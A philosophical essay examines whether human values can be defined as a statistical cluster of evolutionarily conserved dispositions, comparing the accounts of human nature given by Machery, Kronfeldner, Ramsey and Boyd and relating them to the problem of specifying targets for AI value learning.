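# Whether human values can be specified as a statistical cluster of conserved dispositions

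## The proposal and the concepts it relies on

"Human values" can mean what people ought to care about or what they do care about. One descriptive account identifies human values with the motives, feelings and standards of judgement that most people share because of their common ancestry. Its philosophical groundwork comes largely from a dispute among philosophers of biology over whether humans have a nature at all. Anthropologists, psychologists and biologists have gathered the relevant evidence, mostly while studying other questions. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers are also interested, because anyone who wants a machine to learn human values has to specify what it should learn.

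The proposal, pieced together from several authors, is that a value counts as a human value if it rests on a disposition that most humans have and that biological descent has conserved. A disposition is a tendency to feel, judge or act in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. Someone who would panic at the sight of a snake has that disposition even if she never sees one.

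### Where the parts come from

In *A Plea for Human Nature* (2008), Machery combines the two conditions by defining human nature as the properties that humans tend to have because of how their species evolved. His definition covers properties of every kind, including walking on two legs, so the proposal's restriction to values does not come from him.

The word "conserved" comes from the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner. In *What's Left of Human Nature?* (2018), she counts a typical trait as part of human nature if the developmental resources that make a difference to it have persisted over evolutionary time through biological rather than cultural inheritance. Developmental resources are whatever an organism uses to build the trait, including genes.

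The psychologists Tooby and Cosmides, in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990), use a narrower concept: a species-typical collection of complex psychological adaptations, meaning mechanisms that natural selection built because of what they do. They argue that these mechanisms should be much the same in everyone, even though each person is genetically unique. A complex adaptation needs many genes to develop, and sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation, so if people differed much in those genes, hardly any child would inherit the full set.

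Roger Dearnaley's *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an essay for AI researchers, makes the step from human nature to "human values" most plainly. It equates human values with the evolved mechanisms behind the moral intuitions that most people share.

These authors would not all list the same traits. Suppose the love of music is a by-product of abilities that evolved for hearing and speech. It could count for Machery, who includes by-products and even traits that spread by chance, but Tooby and Cosmides's wording would exclude it.

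The two conditions do not always coincide. The philosopher Tim Lewens, writing in New Humanist (2016), describes a marine crustacean, *Paracerceis sculpta*, whose males come in three types: large ones that guard groups of females, small fast ones that dart in to mate, and ones that look like females and sneak in. Natural selection maintains all three, so evolution can produce a trait that only a minority of a species has. A trait can also be common without clearly meeting the second condition. People in all societies imitate each other, but the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that babies learn to do this, partly from mirrors and from joining in what others do. Her view is contested. If she is right, even a capacity as basic as imitation becomes a hard case, because much of what explains the ability would be cultural.

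### Disposition, preference, value and norm

Suppose a woman on a train unwraps a sandwich opposite a stranger who has no food, and feels uneasy about eating in front of someone hungry. Her unease comes from a disposition, which she still had on earlier journeys when the carriage was empty. Her preference is how she ranks the options available to her, and today she would rather eat the whole sandwich than give away half. She is a little ashamed of that preference because generosity is one of her values, which are the things she treats as worth wanting, protecting or doing. Passengers in this part of the world also expect anyone who unwraps food to offer it round, and they think badly of people who don't. This expectation is a social norm, which belongs to the group and would exist even if she disagreed with it.

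An observer who sees her hold out half the sandwich cannot tell which of these motivated her. She might have offered it only to avoid disapproving looks.

The example also shows how heavily the proposal depends on the words "rests on". The same woman may be disposed to envy a passenger with a better lunch and wish she weren't, so listing people's dispositions does not by itself identify their values. Where a disposition does contribute to a value, other things contribute too. Her unease helps explain why she prizes generosity, but so do her parents and perhaps her religion. In another country the same unease might support a duty to feed guests, or a rule against eating in public. A defender of the proposal therefore has to establish the link between disposition and value case by case, and showing that the disposition is old and widespread is not enough.

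### Three senses of "universal"

A trait may be called universal because every person has it, because most people have it, or because it occurs in every society. Writers easily confuse these senses. The anthropologist Konner, in *The Evolution of Childhood* (2010), distinguishes five meanings. One covers behaviour that all normal members of every known society show, such as smiling in greeting. This is close to "every person", but the word "normal" allows some exceptions. Another covers behaviour universal within one age group or sex. Healthy newborns everywhere, but not adults, have the Moro reflex, in which a startled baby flings out its arms. Konner also includes statistical regularities that hold in all populations but not for all individuals, such as the sex difference in physical aggressiveness.

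The proposal uses the second sense, "most people", which neither implies "every society" nor follows from it. A practice could occur in every society but involve only a few specialists in each. The dozen most populous countries hold more than half of humanity, so a trait that everyone there had would be shared by most people even if it were missing from hundreds of small societies. An ethnographer's finding that all known societies have some practice therefore does not show that most people take part in it, and a survey of many thousands of people in large countries provides little evidence about the small societies it left out.

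What people do can also differ from what they are disposed to do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives lullabies as an example. Parents sing them across a wide range of societies, but one people in Paraguay, the Northern Aché, apparently stopped after several sharp falls in their numbers, which also cost them other elaborate parts of their culture. Even so, the psychological mechanisms for producing and responding to lullabies seem universal. If they are, the disposition behind the behaviour may have no exceptions, even though the behaviour itself is only near-universal.

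That is a reasonable reading of the Aché case, but this kind of reasoning is dangerous. If every missing behaviour can count as an untriggered disposition, no observation could count against a claim of universality. The claim needs support that does not depend on the behaviour itself, such as a test of how infants respond to lullabies in a place where nobody sings them.

### Why the proposal is statistical

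Essentialists, who held an older view of human nature, looked for a property that all humans have, not just most, and that only humans have. Descartes thought that language set humans apart from animals and machines; others have proposed reason, morality, humour or the knowledge of death. The model for such a property is the atomic number of a chemical element. Every atom of gold has 79 protons, no atom of any other element does, and this number helps explain why gold is yellow.

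Kronfeldner, Roughley and Toepfer explain in *Recent Work on Human Nature* (2014) that a property is necessary for being human if all humans have it, since an organism without it is then not human. The property is sufficient if only humans have it, since any organism with it is then human. Traditionally, an essence is also intrinsic, meaning it lies in the organism itself and not in its relations to other organisms.

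The philosopher of biology David Hull attacked this picture in *On Human Nature* (1986). With some help from later commentators, his argument goes like this:

1. A species is a branch of a family tree. An organism belongs to it because of whom it descends from.
2. Species evolve, in large part by natural selection, and selection has nothing to work on unless the members of a species differ. Variation is essential to species.
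3. It is therefore very unlikely that any set of traits is the same in all members. If all living humans did happen to share some set, this would be largely an accident of the present moment, and a child born without one of the traits tomorrow would still be human.
4. So no intrinsic trait defines membership in the human species. If "human nature" means a set of such defining traits, there is no human nature.

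Lewens compares the first step to membership of the Royal Family, which depends on who one's parents are, not on bodily features. An atom of gold, by contrast, need not descend from other gold. The third step is well supported. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* points out that people who lack legs, inner organs or the capacity for language are still biologically human. Genes do not help the essentialist either. Kronfeldner and colleagues cite the philosopher Samir Okasha for the point that no gene is common to all and only the members of a species. Even a gene or trait that all members shared might not be unique to them, because related species inherit the same genes and unrelated species sometimes evolve the same traits.

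A few philosophers, such as Michael Devitt and Stephen Boulter, hold that there must be hidden essences, since otherwise the obvious similarity between humans has no explanation. Kronfeldner and colleagues answer that common descent explains the similarity well enough, just as it explains why members of a family look alike. Their answer seems right, and it reflects the consensus in philosophy of science. But that consensus is about essences, and Hull's conclusion about human nature also needs the assumption that a nature has to be an essence. A reviewer of *What's Left of Human Nature?* observes that most later participants in the debate have dropped this assumption, along with the "all and only" requirement.

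Hull anticipated that someone might replace the strict essence with a "statistically characterized" one, so that an organism counts as human if it has enough of the properties on some list, none of them compulsory. His reply, in a passage that Machery quotes, draws on the history of phenetic taxonomy, which sorted organisms by overall similarity. He objects that if biologists consider only which traits vary together, they can divide organisms into species in indefinitely many ways, and the groups depend on which traits they chose to measure.

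As Machery points out, this objection applies only to clusters used to decide who is human, not to every definition of human values as a cluster. The proposal uses descent to decide who is human, and uses the cluster only to describe what those people are mostly like.

A milder form of the difficulty remains, because whether a disposition passes the majority test depends on how specific its description is. Nearly all parents care what happens to their children, but far fewer parents worldwide want a daughter to choose her own husband. Both are descriptions of parental concern, and the frequencies alone do not show which is the right one to count.

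So the proposal's claims are about a population. This means that a person who lacks a typical disposition is neither a counterexample nor a lesser human being, and that other animals may have the same dispositions. The list can also change, because the frequencies of dispositions change as the species evolves.

### Why value learning needs a target

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people value from evidence such as their behaviour, judgements or writing, instead of having programmers supply a fixed list. The evidence does not determine what the system should infer from it. Suppose a man buys cigarettes every morning and tells his doctor every year that he wants to stop. A system might predict his purchases perfectly, but whether it has learned what he values depends on a definition of values that his purchases do not contain. Without that definition, nobody can say when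 the system has made a mistake. Naming some values in words does not solve this problem either. In the talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), Klingefjord used the example of the written principles for the AI model Claude, which told it to favour responses that encourage freedom; two people can mean quite different things by "freedom", and the word does not indicate when it applies. The best-known attempt at a general definition is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would converge on wanting if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Dearnaley objects that it is very hard to be sure that this process converges on anything, and proposes shared evolved intuitions as a firmer basis.

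Whether the definition offers a firmer basis depends first on which dispositions meet both conditions. The list may be long, or it may be short and too vague to guide anyone. It also depends on how the definition handles values that differ between people and places. In comments on his essay, Dearnaley says that his definition does not provide an answer where people disagree, but he allows it to include conditional tendencies, such as giving more weight to social cohesion if one's society was in danger during one's youth. How much variation such tendencies could account for is an empirical question.

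Even if human values can be specified as a cluster of conserved dispositions, it remains open whether AI systems should be aligned with that cluster. One of Machery's examples of a trait that could belong to human nature is bias against outsiders. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, describe AI alignment as the problem of aligning AI systems with an appropriate set of values, and neither the frequency nor the ancestry of a disposition shows that it is appropriate. Hull had already warned that anyone who bases ethics on human nature "is basing it on historical happenstance".

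## Definitions by frequency and evolutionary origin

Machery and Kronfeldner define human nature precisely enough that a reader can check particular traits against their definitions. Both definitions classify a trait by how common it is and how the species came to have it. The proposal about human values applies the same two criteria to dispositions, so most of the difficulties that critics have found in the definitions also apply to it.

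### Machery's two conditions

Machery calls his definition the nomological, or lawlike, account of human nature. Its laws are generalisations about people that allow exceptions. In most human families, both parents invest in the children. Most people can speak, but a child whom nobody talks to will not learn to. Most people react with fear to an unexpected noise, but someone with an impaired amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, may not. Aristotle thought that people resemble one another because they share a nature. Machery instead starts with the resemblances and uses "human nature" as a name for those that evolution explains. The philosopher Richard Kim calls this the "statistical concept" of human nature in *Is There Such a Thing as 'Human Nature'?*, published by Big Questions Online.

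The first condition is that humans "tend" to have the trait. Grant Ramsey writes in *Human Nature* (2023) that Machery elsewhere takes this to mean more than half of all people. The belief that the son of a god died on a cross in Jerusalem fails this condition. Machery says that one human in six holds it, which looks low because about three in ten people are Christians, but they are still a minority.

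The second condition is that people have the trait as a result of the evolution of their species. Nearly everyone believes that water is wet, so this belief meets the first condition, but Machery excludes it because each person learns it by touching water.

Nobody could learn that water is wet without a sense of touch and a capacity to form beliefs, and humans evolved both. Machery grants that evolution probably contributes to every trait people have in common, so the second condition seems to exclude nothing. He answers that only some of these traits have what biologists call an ultimate explanation. A proximate explanation of shame describes what happens in the person, who notices that others have seen her cheat, feels her face grow hot and looks away. An ultimate explanation describes how her lineage came to have the emotion. Machery, citing the anthropologist Daniel Fessler, thinks that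 human shame is probably a modified form of an emotion that the last common ancestors of humans and the great apes already had. People have presumably believed that water is wet for as long as there have been people, but this belief is not a modified form of an earlier trait, so for Machery it has no evolutionary history.

As it stands, that test is too broad, because customs also descend from earlier customs. The rules of football, for example, developed out of the rules of older games. In a 2012 reply to Lewens, Machery divides ultimate explanations into those that appeal to cultural evolution, organic (biological) evolution, or both. He counts a trait as part of human nature only if its ultimate explanation appeals to organic evolution, which excludes knowledge of the rules of football. He accepts that imitation would also be excluded if Heyes is right that babies learn it.

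Machery defended the account again in *Doubling Down on the Nomological Notion of Human Nature*, the first chapter of Hannon and Lewens's *Why We Disagree about Human Nature* (2018). According to Goodrich's review of the book, he adds that traits with a long evolutionary history are "likely to be insensitive to education and cultural factors". This is an empirical claim that doesn't follow from the definition. In 2008 Machery had allowed that social learning can help explain how an evolved trait develops in each person. For example, shame could be as old as he thinks even if upbringing determines most of what people are ashamed of.

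### Kronfeldner's revision

Kronfeldner agrees that the trait must be typical and that typicality is not enough. If it were, she points out in *What's Left of Human Nature?*, burying the dead and carrying mobile phones would be part of human nature. She thinks Machery is right to look to the past, but that "evolved" is still too broad, mainly because culture evolves too. His distinction between organic and cultural evolution partly answers this objection. She goes further by applying the historical requirement to the developmental resources that make a difference to the trait, rather than to the trait itself. Biological inheritance must have conserved those resources.

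Language, which she treats as a clear case, shows how the definition works. Only a minority of people speak any given language, so the trait first needs a more abstract description under which it is typical, such as "speaks some language". One then identifies the resources that make a difference to whether someone has the trait, and asks how they reach each new generation. The trait is part of human nature if they arrive through reproduction and have done so reliably over evolutionary time. A trait whose resources arrive only through teaching or custom, such as carrying a phone, is not part of human nature, however common it is.

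The shift from traits to resources makes sense biologically, because children do not inherit finished traits but develop them anew from genes and other resources. But it complicates the phrase "a cluster of conserved dispositions". In her own chapter for Hannon and Lewens's book, Kronfeldner (2018) separates three things that people call human nature: what determines who is human, the bundle of properties that describes human life, and what explains those properties. Dispositions are part of the description, while what biological inheritance conserves is part of the explanation, which she defines as a "statistical cluster" of biologically inherited developmental resources that are prevalent and have been stable for a considerable part of human evolution. She locates this cluster in the population, not in each individual. In her terms, then, biological inheritance conserves the resources from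 which people develop their dispositions, and someone who knew every resource in the cluster would still have to work out which dispositions it helps to produce.

### Traits that only some people have

A majority rule excludes traits that belong to one sex. If men and women evolved different ways of choosing mates, neither way is part of human nature on Machery's account. In 2008 he defended this on practical grounds. He argued that a concept that picks out similarities is useful because social scientists spend much of their time on differences between people, and people ordinarily notice differences more readily than similarities. He also admitted in a note that he was strongly attracted to the opposite policy.

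Ramsey thinks the rule leaves out too many of the species' distinctive traits. Only a minority of humans go through menopause, but it is very rare among other mammals (toothed whales are the best-known exception), and biologists want to know why humans have it. A colony of the leafcutter ant *Atta cephalotes* has one large, long-lived queen, soldiers with powerful jaws, workers that harvest leaves, tiny workers that tend an underground fungus garden, and winged males. A biologist who listed only what most of these ants have in common would similarly leave out the queen's fertility and the soldiers' jaws. Ramsey also sees no principled way to repair the rule, since lowering the threshold to 40% would let in some of the excluded traits but be just as arbitrary.

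Lewens had already called the exclusion arbitrary, noting that scientists who study the evolution of behaviour are happy to count traits of one sex as human nature. In his reply, Machery concedes that his practical argument is weak and that the rule needs a stronger one. He first assigns the excluded traits to morphs, the biological term for distinct forms within a species. He says that each morph has its own nature, which includes everything in the nature of the species plus some further traits. Menopause would then belong to the nature of human females. He then argues that if the traits of each sex count as human nature, there is no good reason to exclude the distinctive traits of families or of populations that evolved in different regions, and that counting them all would make the concept useless.

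The appeal to morphs answers Ramsey's objection about menopause fairly well, because it loses no information about the species. But it complicates the proposal about values. If men and women differed in some evolved motive, there would be one list of values for humans and a longer one for each sex.

The slippery slope argument is less convincing. Machery considers counting only morphs that occur wherever the species lives, which would include the sexes and exclude regional populations and families. He replies that this limit probably appeals to people only because they associate human nature with being widespread, and that they might as well require the traits themselves to be widespread. But a trait can occur in every human population without occurring in most humans, and someone could reasonably care about whether it occurs in every population. A strict test of "more than half" also has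 an odd result, because males slightly outnumber females among living people. A trait that every male and no female had would pass, while a trait that every female and no male had would fail. Machery would exclude both because neither is shared by humans in general, so by "most" he seems to mean more than a bare majority.

### Traits that come in degrees

Ramsey points out that height, unlike having a stomach, is not something people either have or lack. If researchers measured finely enough, no two people would have the same height. A category such as "between 150 and 200 cm" would include most adults, but if the categories were narrow enough, none would contain half of humanity. Under a definition by frequency, whether a height belongs to human nature therefore depends on where researchers draw the boundaries.

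Values vary by degree from person to person, as height does, rather than being simply present or absent, like a stomach. For example, researchers could ask everyone in the world how strongly they agree that people should respect authority, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

| Score | People who give this score | People who give this score or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100% |
| 2 | 10% | 95% |
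| 3 | 15% | 85% |
| 4 | 20% | 70% |
| 5 | 20% | 50% |
| 6 | 18% | 30% |
| 7 | 12% | 12% |

Whether respect for authority passes the majority test depends on the minimum score that counts as respecting it, even when nobody's attitude changes. If the minimum is 4, 70% of people qualify and the disposition passes, but if it is 6, only 30% qualify and it fails. If it is 5, exactly half qualify, so the disposition passes if the rule requires "at least 50 percent" and fails if it requires "more than 50 percent". Ramsey uses both phrases, one sentence apart, when he explains Machery's threshold.

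Kronfeldner's use of abstraction suggests a reply, which is to ask whether people respect authority at all rather than whether they respect it a great deal. In the example, 95% score 2 or more, so the disposition easily qualifies. This is informative because one can imagine a species whose members never deferred to anyone. But it doesn't show how much respect people think authority deserves, and someone who scores 2 will disagree with someone who scores 7 about whether to obey many orders. Kronfeldner also observes that abstraction can make almost any trait typical, so anyone who relies on an abstract description needs a separate reason for choosing it.

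Sometimes scores fall into two separate groups, with few people in between, and the gap is a natural place to put the cutoff. The invented scores have no gap, so the best a defender of the definition could do is publish the whole table without a cutoff. Ramsey would welcome that, because his account describes how traits are distributed instead of sorting them.

### Counting people and counting societies

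In his reply to Lewens, Machery says the traits that count are those shared by "most human beings across most cultures". A trait must therefore be common across cultures as well as among individuals.

In another hypothetical case, humanity consists of ten societies. Two large ones contain 60% of all people, and 90% of people in each hold a certain value. The other eight contain the remaining 40%, and only 10% of people in each hold it. The share of all people who hold the value is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10, or 58%. If each society counts equally, the average is (2 × 90% + 8 × 10%) ÷ 10, or 26%. Most people therefore hold the value, but it is a minority view in eight of the ten societies. It meets a definition that requires a value to be held by most human beings, but not one that also requires it to be held by most people in most cultures.

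Another drawback of counting individuals is that birth rates can change the answer. If the two large societies shrank to 45% of humanity while everyone's opinions stayed the same, the share of people who hold the value would drop to 46%, and the value would no longer be typical.

Counting societies keeps large ones from dominating the average, but someone has to decide where one society ends and the next begins. If an anthropologist treated the eight small societies as a single people with regional differences, there would be three societies instead of ten, and the average would rise from 26% to 63%. Both methods are valid, but they measure different things, so a researcher who calls a value typical should say which method she used.

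### Typical traits and typical people

A list of typical traits can also mislead readers into thinking that a typical person has them all. Suppose that 80% of people have each of ten traits, and that the traits are independent of one another. Only about 11% of people (0.8¹⁰) would have all ten, even though a large majority would have each one. If 51% of people had each trait, about one person in 840 would have all ten.

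These figures are also illustrative, and real dispositions are unlikely to be independent. The share of people with every trait would be 80% if the same 80% had them all, and zero if the missing traits were spread so that everyone lacked at least one. The majority test does not distinguish between these cases because it measures each trait separately.

Machery never claimed that anyone has every trait on the list, so this doesn't refute him, but it does limit what follows from the list. In the independent case, about 68% of people have at least eight of the ten traits, but few have all ten. If the traits were values, a policy that suited someone with all ten might suit only a small part of the population.

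### Genes and culture as joint causes

Machery's second condition has drawn as much criticism as his first. Lewens argued against it, and Ramsey called Lewens's criticisms sound in *How Human Nature Can Inform Human Enhancement* (2012).

In his 2023 book, Ramsey argues that scientists can sensibly ask whether evolution or learning explains a difference between two individuals, but not whether one or the other explains a single person's trait, because every trait needs both genes and an environment. If one person has blue eyes and another brown, the reason is a genetic variant that probably arose between 6,000 and 10,000 years ago. If two people can both sing but only one sings the blues, the reason is cultural. Culture does not explain the difference between a blues singer and a chimpanzee, however, because a chimpanzee would not learn to sing the blues no matter how much it heard them. The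 explanation for the same trait therefore depends on which individuals are being compared.

Heritability statistics do not solve this problem. Heritability measures how much of the variation in a trait within a population is due to genetic variation. Ramsey imagines fir trees growing in different conditions, some in rich soil and full sun, others among rocks or in the shade. Most of the variation in their height comes from these conditions, so heritability is low. If trees of the same genetic stock had all grown in rich soil and full sun, heritability would be high, because little except their genes would differ. High heritability therefore doesn't show that genes play a special part in making any one tree grow.

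Machery has a good reply. His condition concerns the history of a lineage, so he can accept everything Ramsey says about development. Shame could descend from an emotion in ancestral apes even if no child develops it without other people around. But Machery must give up any suggestion that a trait's evolutionary history makes learning unimportant to it, and his 2018 remark about insensitivity to education comes close to suggesting that.

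The complaint that nobody can apply the condition in practice is harder to answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that learning matters to the history of populations as well as to the development of individuals. Each generation changed its surroundings, partly through what it had learned, and later generations evolved in those changed surroundings. An ultimate explanation of a human motive may therefore have to mention tools, camps and customs at many points. Machery's 2012 wording seems to allow for this, since an explanation that combines organic and cultural evolution still appeals to organic evolution. But the condition excludes fewer traits as he accepts more of these mixed explanations.

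Machery also anticipates that Lewens will find it arbitrary to separate organic from cultural evolution. He answers that he is trying to make explicit the concept that scientists of human behaviour already use, and that they plausibly need the distinction. That may justify the distinction in an account of what those scientists mean by "human nature", but someone who wants to know what humans value has less reason to accept it. If most people in most societies came to prize literacy, the recent invention of writing would be a strange reason to deny that they valued it. Under the proposal, though, literacy is a human value only if it rests on some older disposition, such as curiosity or a wish for standing.

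Kronfeldner's definition avoids one of these problems because she asks what makes a difference to a trait, not what produces it in a single person. Ramsey regards this as an apparent improvement. But as the blues singer shows, a cause makes a difference only relative to some comparison, so her definition can be applied only after someone has chosen what to compare. She accepts something close to this in *What's Left of Human Nature?*, where she argues that people's explanatory interests help determine which causes they treat as relevant, and that the content of human nature in the explanatory sense changes with those interests. This makes the definition less neutral than it first appears.

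### Milk and language

Ramsey's main counterexample to Kronfeldner is the ability of some adults to digest milk. Babies everywhere produce lactase, an enzyme that breaks down the sugar in milk. Many people stop producing it after weaning, but others continue. This trait, called lactase persistence, is common among Europeans, rare in Southeast Asia and patchy across Africa and India. It is associated with a history of herding. People in north-western Anatolia seem to have been using milk some 8,000 years ago. Where people drank milk, genetic variants that maintained lactase production could spread, and disease and famine probably contributed to this.

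Ramsey asks whether biological or cultural inheritance conserved the ability to digest milk in adulthood. Its genetic basis is well known, which suggests biological inheritance. But the genetic variant spread because people drank milk, a custom they learned from their elders, and the custom would not have lasted if milk had kept making them ill. Ramsey concludes that both kinds of inheritance were necessary, that no one can separate them, and that a definition that requires choosing between them fails.

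Kronfeldner could first point out that only about a third of people have the trait. It isn't typical, so on her definition it isn't part of human nature, regardless of what conserved it. This is correct, but the trait could become typical, and then the same problem would return.

She could better reply that Ramsey confuses why a resource spread with how it is transmitted. Milk-drinking helps explain why the variant became common, but the variant passes from parent to child through reproduction, and a child who has it will normally keep producing lactase whether or not anyone teaches her to drink milk. If the definition concerns what makes some adults produce the enzyme and others not, the relevant resource is transmitted biologically. Her definition then handles the case, and it would count lactase persistence as part of human nature if enough people had it for long enough.

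The same reply works less well for language, Ramsey's other example, which is typical of humans, unlike lactase persistence. A child needs to hear or see people using a language to acquire one. Other people's speech is therefore a cultural resource that makes a difference to whether she speaks at all. Stephen Downes makes this point in his review of Kronfeldner's *What's Left of Human Nature?*. Kronfeldner divides the development of language into biological resources and culture, but Downes, drawing on the philosopher Kim Sterelny, argues that the two shaped each other throughout human evolution. A few genes unique to humans would not be enough to explain how language evolved.

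Kronfeldner can fall back on a more abstract trait, the capacity to learn a language, and say that biologically inherited resources account for that. This probably works for language, but it changes the claim from what people do to what they could do with others' help. Many values would need the same treatment. If children everywhere are born ready to pick up whatever rules of fairness the adults around them enforce, that readiness might count as conserved, but the rules, which are what people argue about, would not.

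### A nature that changes

Neither frequency nor evolutionary origin is fixed, and Machery accepts that human nature can change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his example of dark skin, which he says stopped being part of human nature 7,000 years ago, if that is when human skin colour became polymorphic (came to have several distinct forms). On a strict majority reading, however, dark skin would leave human nature only when fewer than half of people had it, which could happen long after the first lighter-skinned people appeared, or never.

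The example also shows that a definition of human nature must specify whom it counts. If it counts everyone who has ever belonged to the species, the traits it includes may differ a good deal from those psychologists find in people today. The encyclopedia dates the origin of *Homo sapiens* to about 150,000 years ago, and the general spread of symbols, complex tools and coordinated hunting to about 50,000 years ago. Many psychological traits that are common now may therefore have been missing from most people for the first two thirds of the species' existence. Counting only people alive today avoids this problem, but the list of traits then needs a date because it can change over time.

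Kronfeldner's definition is less sensitive to recent change, because a trait that became common last century will not have recurred for long enough. The required length of time is a matter of judgement. Lactase persistence has lasted for thousands of years in some populations, which is long in human history but short in evolutionary terms. A disposition that spread after farming began, such as a greater tolerance for living among strangers, might count as conserved by one reasonable standard but be too recent by another.

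## Definitions that keep or reclassify cultural variation

In what social scientists call honour cultures, a man must answer an insult with violence or lose his neighbours' respect. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen studied one such culture, among white men in the American South, in *Culture of Honor* (1996). They reported that the South had more killings that began as arguments than the North, but not more killings during robberies and other crimes. They trace this to the early white settlers, many of whom came from herding families in parts of Britain and Ireland where the law was weak. A herd is much easier to steal than a field of wheat, so a herder with no sheriff to call on gained from a reputation for hitting back hard, even over small things.

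Honour is a useful test case because it matters a great deal to the people who value it, and most people probably don't. Machery and Kronfeldner both require a trait to be typical, so their definitions exclude it. They also exclude the possible fact that honour codes develop in some circumstances and not in others. Several philosophers think a definition of human nature should include such facts. Another option is to keep the typicality requirement but redescribe honour in terms of something Southerners and Northerners share.

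### Patterns across possible lives

Ramsey explains his alternative by comparing it to a way of describing the night sky. One could list the stars that meet a threshold, such as being visible in at least half of night-time viewing conditions, or one could map how all the stars are spread across the sky and where they bunch together. Ramsey prefers the map. He calls definitions that work like the list "trait bin" accounts, because they sort traits into those inside human nature and those outside it. His own "trait cluster" account works like the map and makes no such division.

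Ramsey defines human nature in terms of life histories. A person's life history contains every trait she ever shows, however minor, in order. Each person lives one life history but could have lived many others. Ramsey, for example, became a philosopher and might have become a biologist, though he doubts that he could have won the US National Spelling Bee in any possible life. He defines an individual's nature as the pattern of traits across all the lives that person could have lived, and human nature as the corresponding pattern across all the possible lives of everyone who exists now. A person's circumstances vary across these possible lives, but her genes stay fixed, because enough genetic changes could turn a person into a member of another species.

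For Ramsey, the content of human nature is a large set of statements of the form "if a life contains this, it tends to contain that later". He calls the earlier trait the antecedent and the later one the consequent. He measures each link by its pervasiveness, which is how common the antecedent is across possible lives, and its robustness, which is the probability of the consequent given the antecedent, or P(C | A). Few lives include a dose of cyanide, but nearly all that do end soon afterwards, so the link between cyanide and death has low pervasiveness and high robustness. Smoking is much more common, but its link with lung cancer is much less robust.

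Ramsey, in *Trait bin and trait cluster accounts of human nature* (2018), uses the example of hematite, an iron ore, to explain why he includes possible lives that nobody has lived. Hematite ranges in colour from black to pale orange, but it leaves a reddish streak when scraped across unglazed porcelain. The streak is one of the best ways to identify the mineral, even though hardly any of the world's hematite will ever be tested this way. Similarly, people would lose bone density in space even if there were no astronauts in orbit. This reasoning suits a definition of values that relies on dispositions. For example, an accountant in Oslo who has never hit anyone may have possible lives in which he grew up without police and became quick to fight.

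The table below uses invented figures to show how the honour case might look. Each row covers part of the row above it. In 20% of all possible lives, the person comes to believe that insults call for violence.

| Conditions in which the person grows up | Share of possible lives with these conditions (pervasiveness) | Share of those lives that include the belief (robustness) |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves are a common worry | 50% | 30% |
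| Thieves are a common worry and no authority punishes them | 20% | 60% |
| The same, and the family's wealth is in livestock | 5% | 80% |

A majority rule excludes the belief, because only one life in five includes it. Ramsey would keep all three rows. The rows also show a trade-off that Stotz and Griffiths, in *A Developmental Systems Account of Human Nature* (2018), find in his scheme. Adding conditions to an antecedent usually improves what it predicts about each life, but it then applies to fewer lives.

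The weak point is that the percentages depend on which possible lives are counted. Ramsey varies how a person encounters the environments available to her, but it isn't obvious how wide a range of environments that includes. Almost none of the accountant's possible lives lack police if they all take place in modern Norway, but many do if they include childhoods anywhere on Earth. Someone also has to decide how much weight each possible life gets. Ramsey says that robustness concerns how traits are actually related, not how anyone could find out. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't settle the weighting. In practice, a researcher would have to estimate the percentages from actual people, and those who grow up without police differ from other people in many other ways.

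### The charge of admitting everything

Critics think Ramsey's account is empty because it excludes no human trait. Machery objects that every trait a human could have appears in some possible life. Learning that a trait belongs to human nature would therefore give no reason to expect anyone to have it, and saying that a trait is "due to human nature" would explain nothing. Kronfeldner argues that the account is too inclusive to have any "contrastive power". She adds that having a nature that contains every possible trait is no different from having no nature, and compares this to the limitless freedom that existentialists such as Sartre believed in.

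Ramsey replies that both critics still picture human nature as a bin of traits. He agrees that a bin holding every trait would be useless, but he claims that traits are not scattered at random over people's lives, which could have been false. This claim is also close to the opposite of limitless freedom, because the links between traits show how one part of a life constrains another. The links can also explain traits. If several siblings are depressed, one can cite the abuse they suffered as children and the general link between abuse and depression. In Ramsey's view, Machery's account is no better at explaining. He compares it to labelling the hundred smallest parts of a car "small", which does not show that smallness causes them.

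He also argues that scientists already study human nature in his sense. He looked through issues of *American Psychologist*, the journal of the American Psychological Association, and found that the articles mostly connect one trait with another, such as childhood bullying with problems in adulthood, or team training with fewer errors. He rarely found research restricted to traits that most people have or that have an evolutionary history. He acknowledges that the sample is small and informal. Even a large sample would show only what psychologists study, and they might study associations because their statistical methods detect them well.

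The reply answers the charge of emptiness. The claim that men who grow up without police are more likely to answer insults with violence is informative whether or not most men do so. But the reply doesn't address Machery's valid point that people often want a concept of human nature to be selective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ramsey's human nature as a label for a list of highly diverse causal connections, which includes the effects of both cyanide and a lawless childhood. Someone who asks what humans value would have to pick out the connections that involve values and then decide what to do with them, because the connections alone do not favour the Southerner's view of insults or the Northerner's.

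### Clusters that something holds together

The philosopher Richard Boyd also describes species in terms of clusters, but he uses the word differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he starts by asking what makes a category a natural kind, meaning one that supports explanations and predictions. Boyd thinks gold, the traditional model of a natural kind, sets too strict a standard. He proposes that many kinds are homeostatic property clusters, groups of properties that tend to occur together because some of them help produce or sustain others, or because underlying mechanisms keep them together. No single property has to be present in every member.

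Storms are one of his examples. In a thunderstorm, moist air rises and cools, its water vapor condenses, and the heat this releases keeps the air rising. Tall clouds, gusts and heavy rain therefore tend to occur together, though some storms produce little rain. He also lists galaxies and capitalism, but his main example is species. Common descent helps explain why members of a species resemble one another, and the mechanisms that maintain this resemblance can lie partly outside the organism, such as in surroundings that earlier generations built.

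Boyd partly answers Hull's complaint that statistical groupings depend on which traits biologists measure by counting only properties that some causal process keeps together. His account still doesn't provide a test for membership of *Homo sapiens*, but descent already provides one.

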